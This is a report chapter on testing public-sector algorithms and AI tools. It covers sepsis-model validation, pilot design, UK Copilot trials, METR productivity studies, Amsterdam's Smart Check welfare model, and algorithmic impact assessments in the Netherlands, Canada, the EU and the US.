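Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version did better in all four, and this time the results were close to Epic's own figures.

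It still gave many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to look at 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

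Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much the choice of measure affects such results. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the version without local adjustment and hiding its scores from staff. The usual method keeps only the highest score from each stay or, if the patient develops sepsis, from the eight hours before it. This gave an AUC of 0.86. But it ignores false alarms given earlier to patients who later develop sepsis, and patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62.

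| Version and test | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 12% |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second version, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Second version, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Second version, Boston, one score per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
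| Second version, Boston, hour by hour | 0.62 | 4% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tests used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis. Of the two recent studies, the one by Wong, Currey and colleagues recommends silencing repeat alerts. But in the Boston study, silencing them for eight hours reduced the hourly AUC to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one. A hospital should test the model with its silencing rule on. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

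### What the safeguards cost and miss

No single safeguard catches every fault.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set, which an outsider keeps and uses once | Fewer cases for training, and a new set for each retest | Leaky fields that are also in the sealed records |
| Analysis plan, registered before testing | Less freedom to respond to surprises | A bad test that the team planned in advance, or trial runs it kept quiet |
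| Simple baseline | An analyst's time | Whether either method is good enough to use |
| Independent validation | Time, and access to the model and data | Other places and later periods |
| Results by subgroup | Many more cases, and records of who belongs to each group | Groups that nobody recorded |

A sealed test set works well in modelling competitions, where the organisers keep the answers until the end. The ministry's main expense would be obtaining reliable answers. Investigating 10,000 randomly chosen claims at £120 each would cost £1.2m and find about 200 frauds, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about four percentage points. Investigating 1,000 would cost £120,000 but find only about 20 frauds, widening the margin to about 13 points. Investigating only the 670 flagged claims would cost £80,400 and show what share were fraudulent, but not how many frauds the system had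 missed.

An analysis plan should list the measure, the threshold, the baseline, the groups and the number of models the team has already tried. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that developers also fill in a "model info sheet", in which they would justify each step that could cause leakage. They accept that developers could still make false statements on the sheet, and that outsiders can verify it only if they can rerun the analysis.

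Average results can hide poor performance in a subgroup. In the Boston study, the single-score AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69. At the chosen threshold, about 32% of these older patients without sepsis would have triggered an alert, compared with 1% of those under 34. The model also caught only 35% of the 54 sepsis cases in the youngest group, though that figure is uncertain because there were so few cases. Performance was similar for men and women and across racial groups, so an agency that checked only sex and race would have missed the difference by age.

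Independent validation is the most useful of the five if the validators use new cases. In those cases, a field that staff fill in later will still be empty, and a model that beat others by luck will probably lose its advantage. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery* illustrates how large the drop may be. In that review, the four models with an AUC above 0.90 came from single hospitals, with between 82 and 539 patients. Two studies with 6,236 and 30,926 patients reported AUCs of only 0.68 and 0.71.

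The ministry could have its model score a month of incoming claims without showing the scores to anyone, and then investigate a random sample. The investigations would take time, but the ministry could wait for them to finish before paying for the full system. The Michigan results on the first Epic model came three years after its release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

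## Running a pilot that can show failure

An accurate model may still make no difference to the work an agency bought it for. The agency can test this with a pilot, in which some staff use the system on real work for a limited time before the agency decides whether to adopt it fully. Many pilots are no use as tests because no possible result would count against the system. If a department lends a tool to people who asked for it and later asks them whether it helped, most will say yes. They may be right, but they might have said the same about a tool that saved no time.

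### What a pilot needs

A pilot needs a comparison group because results can change for reasons unrelated to the tool. If caseworkers close 8% more cases between January and March, the tool may have helped, or claimants may have sent simpler cases. The best comparison comes from a lottery, in which the agency draws names from everyone who wants the tool and makes the rest wait until the pilot ends. The people who wait are as keen to use the tool as those who get it, so enthusiasm can't explain a difference in their results.

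The pilot also needs outcome measures that don't depend on what users think of the tool, such as cases closed, errors found by an independent checker, or the number of days a claimant waits. The agency should record these before the pilot too. Staff opinions are still worth collecting, since a tool that staff hate will fail even if it makes them faster, but the questions have to let them report problems as well as benefits.

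The pilot's length should be fixed in advance so that the sponsor can't extend it until a good month arrives. A standard significance test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. If the sponsor runs the test at five evenly spaced dates and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. It should still always be possible to stop the pilot early because the system is hurting people.

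Finally, the agency should agree on a threshold for stopping and name the person who will apply it. Without a threshold, a sponsor can explain away any disappointing result by saying that staff needed more training or that the next version will be better. Either claim may be true, but it justifies running another pilot rather than treating this one as a success.

### Three trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

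In autumn 2024, British government departments began testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts, summarises and searches inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Three evaluations followed: the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). They aren't fully independent, because both departments also took part in the cross-government trial that the Government Digital Service evaluated.

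| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 in 12 organisations | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Staff whom each organisation chose | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and people whom colleagues nominated |
| Comparison group | None | Five people in observed tasks, six in interviews | 2,535 non-users |
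| Main evidence | 7,115 survey answers | 300 one-week diaries | 1,716 survey answers from users |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | Savings on most tasks, but no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day |

The 26-minute figure came from a single question. Users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the midpoint of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes. No band allowed for lost time, so someone Copilot slowed by 20 minutes a day had to give the same answer as someone who saved four minutes. If every user had chosen the lowest band, the midpoint method would still have produced a saving of 2.5 minutes.

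The people who answered the survey were also unusually active users. Only 2% had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the inactive 20% saved no time and the others saved as much as the users in the survey, the average saving per licence falls to about 21 minutes. The trial did show that staff liked Copilot, since 82% didn't want to go back to working without it. But it could not show whether departments got more done, and GDS says it could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

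The Department for Business and Trade asked users to record how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department then counted the time spent as a loss if the user had thrown away the result or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This correction reduced the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating an image into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

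The department also watched six people with Copilot and five without it carry out short tasks, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The Copilot users summarised reports faster, in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and better. In Excel, though, they took 25 minutes instead of 21 and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for the others. They made slides faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, while the others scored a perfect 5. So the time savings on data analysis that people reported in their diaries did not appear when someone else timed the work. With only 11 people, one unusually skilled participant could have caused any of these gaps.

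The department's best-known finding, that it had no robust evidence of higher productivity, is weaker than it sounds because testing for productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it. The department had already picked about 300 people by lottery to make the pilot more representative, so it could have run a randomised trial by comparing their work with that of similar staff whom the lottery did not pick.

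Its usage records also make the cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved a day look high. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or about 1.1 a day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure.

Of the three, only the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed a large group of non-users, chosen to match the users' grades and business areas. But it had no measurements from before the trial and relied on what people reported. It estimated that Copilot saved users 10 to 12 minutes a day after adjusting for differences such as grade, age and type of job, and 19 minutes after also adjusting for interest in AI. The department attributes the increase to keen people spending longer on tasks such as searching for information, which hides some of the time they save. It had chosen the fuller analysis in advance, not because it gave the higher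 number. However, it asked users about their initial interest only after they had been using Copilot, and it acknowledges that the experience may have affected their answers. Since adjusting for one attitude changed the estimate this much, adjusting for another that nobody measured could change it again.

It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refers to. It is the average of the department's separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. Together they add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day. Few people do all eight tasks every day, but the 19 minutes still can't be compared with GDS's 26, which was an estimate for the whole day. Some of the task estimates are also hard to believe. Copilot supposedly saved 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, but the business department's diaries showed that it lost time on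 that task (though from only 14 cases).

### What 26 minutes is worth

A working day of 7.4 hours has 444 minutes, so the reported saving of 26 minutes is 5.9% of it. If half of that saving is real, 13 minutes remain. If staff turn half of those into extra output, the gain is 6.5 minutes, or 1.5%. The halves are only illustrations, but both kinds of loss occur. Some of the business department's staff said they spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them, and even for their work, but doesn't close more cases.

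Faster work can also get stuck at the next stage. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers produced more code, but output did not rise as much. With AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks by themselves, review was the bottleneck because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back. A ministry could have the same problem if ten officials draft briefings faster and one director still has to approve them all.

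Even 1.5% might justify the purchase. If an hour of staff time costs £30, and a licence with training and support costs £300 a year, the tool breaks even when it saves ten hours a year, or 2.7 minutes a day over 220 working days. Saving 6.5 minutes a day comes to nearly 24 hours a year, worth about £715. The sponsor therefore doesn't need the 26-minute figure to be true, and would do better to defend a smaller one.

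The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised this sort of evidence in a May 2026 briefing, *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the institute found most studies counted time or money saved, not whether services got better or fairer. Many estimates left out the technology's full lifetime cost, or what else the money could have bought. The institute also found selective use of good results, industry influence on research, and too few studies that followed a tool over time.

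Much of this applies to the Copilot trials, which lasted three to six months and did not measure effects on the public. The business department did report the tasks that Copilot hindered, as the institute recommends. The briefing also warns that tools that automate current methods of estimating productivity can spread the weaknesses of a single study. That concern seems relevant to the £6.3bn estimate of what AI could save the civil service.

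### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial that measured how wrong experienced programmers can be about the time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 people who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they made each forecast, a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that task.

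| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured effect had a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% more time, and relied on the programmers' own records of their hours. But they logged time for each task under both conditions, which is much easier to do accurately than judging overall how much AI has helped. The programmers were optimistic in their forecasts and remained almost as optimistic after doing the work.

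The slowdown finding is now dated, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were considered state of the art in the first half of 2025, and AI agents have since become far more capable. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among people who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less among new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero.

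METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its trial measured, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to these losses. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. An agency that wants a comparison group should therefore recruit it before everyone has the tool. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, just after its trial, which makes a clean comparison much harder now.

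Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but they again depend on people's perceptions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median gains were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People can quickly do many things that weren't worth doing before, as the business department found with its images. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

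A newer design assigns participants different AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, so fewer people had a reason to refuse. The result covers one task and doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working without it, but the same design would suit a department that already has one tool and is deciding whether to pay for a better one.

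Large gains in real organisations are possible. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A public agency can avoid this problem by refusing any contract that lets the supplier decide which pilot results to publish.

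### A threshold the pilot can detect

A pilot can have a comparison group and good measurements and still be too small to show anything. Suppose the output of individual staff has a standard deviation of 30% of the average. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs roughly this many people in each group:

people per group = 15.7 × (30 ÷ gain in per cent)²

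Reliably detecting a gain of 1.5% requires about 6,300 people with the tool and 6,300 without. The cross-government trial had more than enough licences for that, but a department with 1,000 people in each group would reliably detect only gains of 3.8% or more. Measuring people's output before the pilot can reduce the number needed. If that output has a correlation of 0.8 with their output during the pilot, adjusting for it cuts the number needed to detect a 1.5% gain from about 6,300 per group to about 2,300.

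A small agency can instead time one task on which it expects a large effect. Detecting a 20% time saving requires only about 35 people per group if the times vary as much as output does. The agency would then have to check separately whether doing the task faster leads to more finished work.

The threshold should also depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. In the licence example, the tool breaks even if it saves 0.6% of the working day. Even with 6,300 people in each group, a measured gain of 1.5% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so the agency could not be sure the tool had paid for itself. It might reasonably buy a cheap tool anyway if the best estimate was above 0.6% and errors had not risen, provided it could cancel the licences later. But with only 1,000 people in each group, a tool that saved no time would pass that test about one time in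 three.

That would be far too lax for a system that can put people under investigation. For such a system, the agency should require the whole margin of error to be on the right side of the threshold. It should also set separate limits on harm, such as a maximum rate at which the system can wrongly flag people in each group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2023, Amsterdam tried out and then withdrew Smart Check, a model that assessed welfare applications and picked out those that investigators should examine for possible fraud or error. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in 2025 in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

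The city had taken more care than most. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background, and they chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The city hired outside consultants and tested for bias. It also consulted the Participation Council, which speaks for people on benefits and which opposed the project.

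Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reduced the gap by giving some of the old cases more weight in training, and the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications. In the pilot, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, had supported the project but ended it that November.

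The pilot is weak evidence that the safeguards failed, or that other cities should stop trying to build a fair model because such a careful one could not. Reweighting corrects the differences in the old records, which new applicants may not resemble. Short pilots also produce few errors to compare. If a model wrongly flags 25 of 100 honest women and 18 of 100 honest men, for example, the difference could easily be due to chance. The model's failure to beat the caseworkers was a stronger reason for the city to stop, because the model would have been of little use even if its errors had been evenly distributed.

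The pilot can also be seen as a success. The corrected model had looked acceptable when tested on old records, and only live applications showed that it wasn't. The city learned this before it relied on the model for every applicant, and the person who could stop the project did so, despite having backed it.

Before the pilot began, critics such as Hans de Zwart, a Dutch digital rights advocate, had objected that the city should not score applicants for suspicion at all, even if the errors were evenly distributed. No pilot can settle an objection to the goal, so the city needed to answer this one before it built anything.

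After the city withdrew the model, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and they can be biased too. The city could test their choices the same way, by counting how often they wrongly flag women and men, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

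## Impact assessments and rules for approval

Objections to a system's goal, like the one Amsterdam's critics raised, are most useful before an agency has spent money on the system. Many governments now ask agencies to look for such objections through an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, likely effects and safeguards, usually done before the system is used.

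An assessment can counter optimism because the team has to put its expectations in writing. People can feel sure that a fraud model will work well without deciding what "well" means, whom the model might hurt or what else the ministry could do. To answer in writing, the team has to decide these things, and someone can later compare its answers with the results. Several people answer together, so a lawyer or a caseworker can question what the developer takes for granted. The discussion also covers more than a premortem, because it includes harm that a plan could cause even if it meets its goals.

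### The Dutch assessment, part by part

Utrecht University developed the Dutch government's impact assessment in 2021. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations published an English translation, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022). The current version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), covers simple decision rules as well as AI.

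The team must include at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. Gerards and colleagues recommend that four to seven people meet in person with a facilitator for two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with legal research in between. They warn against scheduling the sessions just before a delivery deadline. The 2022 version also suggested inviting a citizen panel or an interest group, especially to discuss the goal.

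| Part | What the team must explain | What can halt the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | The problem, the goal, the legal basis, who is responsible and how to withdraw the system | EU law prohibits the system |
| 2. What? | Where the rules or training data came from, what they assume and what level of quality is good enough | No explicit stop |
| 3. How? | How staff will use the output, how people can report problems, whom the system may harm, and what would count as success | No explicit stop |
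| 4. Human rights | Which rights the system affects and how seriously, whether it will work and whether something less harmful would do | The expected results, or the need for the system, don't justify the harm |
| 5. Conclusion | The interests on each side, the conditions for use and the remaining risks | The responsible official or politician refuses |

Part 4 has the most demanding questions. The team rates the damage to each right as light, medium or serious, depending on how important the right is and how far the system restricts it. A light infringement can be acceptable even if the system brings only a small improvement, but a serious one is acceptable only if the system is likely to be very effective and no alternative would work. A team that can't show this must stop and return to the design stage.

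For the ministry's benefit-fraud model, wrongly stopping someone's payments would probably count as serious. The ministry would therefore need strong evidence that the model finds fraud, such as results from its planned comparison of 1,000 flagged claims with 1,000 random ones. Without that test, the people who proposed the model would be guessing how well it will work.

However, a team can skip these questions if a specific law or court ruling already settles whether the damage is justified. One of them is the clearest question about alternatives, whether the agency could reach its goal without the algorithm. In the 2022 version, the team had to explain at the start why the problem required an algorithm. In the current version, the team answers questions about alternatives in Part 2, but mainly to justify the type of algorithm, and returns to how necessary the system is in Part 5. By then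 the team has spent hours discussing how to build and use it, so a sponsor should ask for the non-algorithmic alternative first.

The 2022 version also told agencies not to use an algorithm if they couldn't make clear who was responsible for it, or if it affected fundamental rights and had no adequate legal basis. The current form asks about both but doesn't repeat those instructions.

The team only advises. A senior official or politician decides, and must knowingly accept or reject any remaining risks. No outside body has to approve the decision. In 2022, the Dutch parliament called for compulsory assessments before agencies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. In a later letter, the Dutch government still only recommended the assessments, while officials explored how to make them more binding for some types of algorithm.

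### What Dutch teams wrote

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) provide the best evidence on the quality of these assessments. They examined ten that five Dutch public bodies had completed using the first version. They judged whether each answer addressed the question and gave reasons, but couldn't check whether it was true.

| Part | Complete answers | Adequate but thin | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
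| 1. Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% |
| 2. What? | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| 3. How? | 57% | 19% | 18% |
| 4. Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% |

The remaining answers were unreadable or irrelevant to the case. Four of the ten assessments were good, while the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Typical quality is probably lower, because the ministry had invited dozens of organisations and only volunteers took part.

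The gaps were often where optimism does the most damage. In three assessments, readers couldn't tell what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. Teams most often failed to complete the test of whether the system was necessary, usually because they hadn't examined alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some teams argued that the algorithm would be effective simply because it improved on the old way of working, but that doesn't show it would achieve its goal.

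Other answers avoided the question. Some teams, when asked whether the data were good enough, named the person who had checked the data but didn't say what that person found. Several wrote "very open" when asked how open they could be about how the algorithm worked. An approver needs no technical knowledge to send such answers back, as in these invented examples for the fraud model.

| Question | Answer to send back | Answer someone can check |
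|---|---|---|
| Are the data good enough? | "The data team monitors quality" | "We reread 200 case files and found the wrong result in 14" |
| What are the alternatives? | "Manual selection is slower" | "A random sample, and a letter asking claimants to update their details; we will test both by June" |
| What would count as success? | "More efficient enforcement" | "At least 60 frauds in 1,000 flagged claims" |
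| Who might suffer? | "Staff will handle cases with care" | "Claimants with varying pay, whom the model may flag more often" |

Blijden and colleagues also interviewed the organisations, all of which found the assessment useful for starting an ethical discussion. This had rarely happened before, and a discussion can be good even if the written answers are short. But the study didn't measure whether any system changed as a result. Some organisations assessed algorithms they already used, and the interviews suggested that by then it could be too late for a meaningful discussion of why the algorithms were needed.

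The same organisations wrote much better privacy assessments. All six that Blijden and colleagues received were reasonable to excellent. The organisations were more familiar with privacy law, and regulators publish guidance on it. Most of them had no human rights lawyer and didn't know what a good answer looked like. Training and worked examples might therefore help, but they won't make a team look for reasons to abandon its own project.

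### Canada, the EU and the United States

Canada has required assessments since 2020, the EU has postponed its requirement until late 2027, and the United States relies on instructions from the White House to federal agencies.

| | Canada | EU, Article 27 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The department | The organisation that uses the system | The federal agency |
| Who reviews | Peer reviewers for higher-impact systems; the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance | A national authority receives the results, but needn't approve them | Someone in the agency who didn't develop the system |
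| What the public sees | The final assessment | A summary from public bodies, with exceptions such as policing | A list of AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not necessarily the assessments |
| What follows a bad result | Stricter safeguards | No automatic ban, though authorities can act against a dangerous system | The agency must fix the system or stop using it, unless it grants a waiver |

Canada's rules cover systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an assessment before a system goes into production. The department should do a first version when design begins and a second to check that the answers match what it built. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*,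 it needs a new assessment if it later makes significant changes.

The EU rule is *Article 27* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, and to businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. As adopted in 2024, it requires an organisation to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom this may affect, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation doesn't have to describe the expected benefits or the alternatives, so it could meet the requirement without asking whether it needs the system at all. The Dutch form adds those questions, and Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) presents it as a way to fulfil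 Article 27.

Organisations were due to start these assessments in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. One reason for the postponement, according to a text from the Council of the EU, was that delays in setting up national frameworks had helped make the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The new date for uses such as benefits and policing is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so there is no record of compliance with Article 27 yet.

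The US rules come from a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects. An official must also accept the remaining risk. The memorandum gave agencies a year to bring existing systems up to this standard.

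The US rules have the toughest consequence on paper, because an agency that can't meet the minimum practices must stop using the system. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. That officer may also be responsible for promoting AI, so outsiders have reason to read the published summaries of waivers closely.

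### How Canada turns answers into a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk points, as a percentage of 169, put the system in one of four levels:

- **Level I (up to 25%):** little or no impact.
- **Level II (26% to 50%):** moderate impact.
- **Level III (51% to 75%):** high impact.
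- **Level IV (76% or more):** very high impact.

Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more peer review and more human involvement in decisions. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%.

Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 59 mitigation points, but with 60 its risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it moves down to Level II. A single mitigation point can therefore determine how much scrutiny a system gets, and the team that wants approval fills in the answers. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 75 mitigation points, so a department can earn the reduction without scoring any of them.

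The tool also requires a team that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the team gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, the lowest score is the most optimistic answer, so a team can get a lower risk score by not knowing. If the team in the example couldn't answer questions worth 12 of its 95 points, it would score 83, or 49%, and be placed in Level II without any mitigation.

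A reviewer can correct for this by scoring the unknown risks a second time, using the highest option for each. If the two totals fall in different levels, the department should find the answers before it continues. Departments could do this without changing the official tool.

The tool's risk score determines which safeguards a department needs, but no score prohibits a system, so the department still has to decide separately whether the system is worth having. Publishing the department's answers partly makes up for this, because journalists and researchers can compare them with what happens later.

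### Who gets assessed, and by whom

A team that is confident its system is harmless may decide that no assessment is needed. Most organisations in the Dutch evaluation had no clear rule for when to start one and decided case by case. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a developer can conclude that its system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive field, if the system only performs, for example, a narrow preparatory task and doesn't profile people.

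The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is worried about such judgements. Its report *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. The study drew on 38 interviews with developers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The interviewees worked in sensitive fields such as asylum, education, employment and policing.

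The study found that many people in these fields don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, according to the EU asylum agency's summary, *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025). They may report in good faith that there are no such risks because they don't know how to look for them. The interviews can't show how common this lack of knowledge is, and they took place before Article 27 applied, but the finding fits the Dutch evidence that teams struggled most with unfamiliar questions about rights and technology.

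When organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, it can be hard to tell whether they are complying. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. Outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer without one had broken the law or had decided that its tool didn't play a large enough part in hiring to count. A government can reduce this problem by requiring agencies to list every system they use and give a short public reason for each one they don't assess.

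### When the assessor is the optimist

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, described the central difficulty in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Regulators need developers to assess their own systems, because developers know the most about how the systems work and the choices behind them. But a developer wants to finish the project, and a company may treat the assessment as a formality that protects it from blame.

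The Dutch interviews suggest that public bodies have a similar problem. Participants tended to describe effects from the organisation's point of view instead of the citizen's, and discussions of rights sometimes turned quickly to how the algorithm would improve them. Some discussion of benefits is legitimate because the form asks about them, but a team that spends most of its time on benefits will probably underestimate the harms. Article 27 adds another source of optimism by letting organisations in similar cases rely on an assessment by the system's developer, who has a commercial interest in the system.

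Selbst still thought assessments worthwhile. Even if a company doesn't change its system, it has to record its choices and tests, and regulators can use those records to write better rules, but only if someone outside the company can read them.

Independent reviewers can help too, but they need the team's knowledge of the system. It makes sense for the team to describe the system and for someone with no stake in it to write the sections on harms and alternatives. The reviewer should report to the official who makes the final decision, not to the project leader. In the United States, the reviewer works for the same agency as the team, which makes it easier to get information but harder to oppose a project that the agency's head wants.

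### Impacts that don't match the harm

An assessment may measure the wrong things even if the assessor is honest. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that experts construct "impacts" so that they can measure and compare them. These impacts are proxies for the harm people suffer, and can be poor ones.

Suppose the fraud model wrongly stops 2% of payments, for an average of nine days. An assessor may record this as a low error rate and a short delay. But a claimant with no savings who goes nine days without money may miss rent and take on new debt. If the ministry then sets and meets a target of seven days, it will improve its measured impact without knowing whether fewer people miss their rent.

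Metcalf and colleagues want the people a system affects to help decide what counts as an impact. In the example, claimants could tell the ministry to count missed rent payments, or to keep paying until an official decides. The Dutch organisations hadn't worked out how to involve such people, and Blijden and colleagues recommend further research on when doing so would help. Agencies should keep measuring impacts in the meantime, because without numbers an official can't tell whether a system harms 20 people or 2,000. But they should record in the assessment which harm each number represents and who agreed that it was a fair measure.

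### Harms that nobody predicts

Christian Sandvig, an American researcher who studies how to audit algorithms, has argued in testimony that many harms can't be foreseen. Amsterdam's developers, for example, would have needed unusual foresight to predict that their corrected welfare model would wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often than others.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat concedes that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development, so it requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule. This only partly helps, because the people who missed a harm the first time may miss it again. A team can prepare better for unforeseen harms by limiting how many people the system reaches at first, making decisions easy to reverse, giving claimants a simple way to report problems, and planning how to return to the old process. The Dutch form covers the last two,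 and an approver should treat a blank answer to either as a reason to delay approval.

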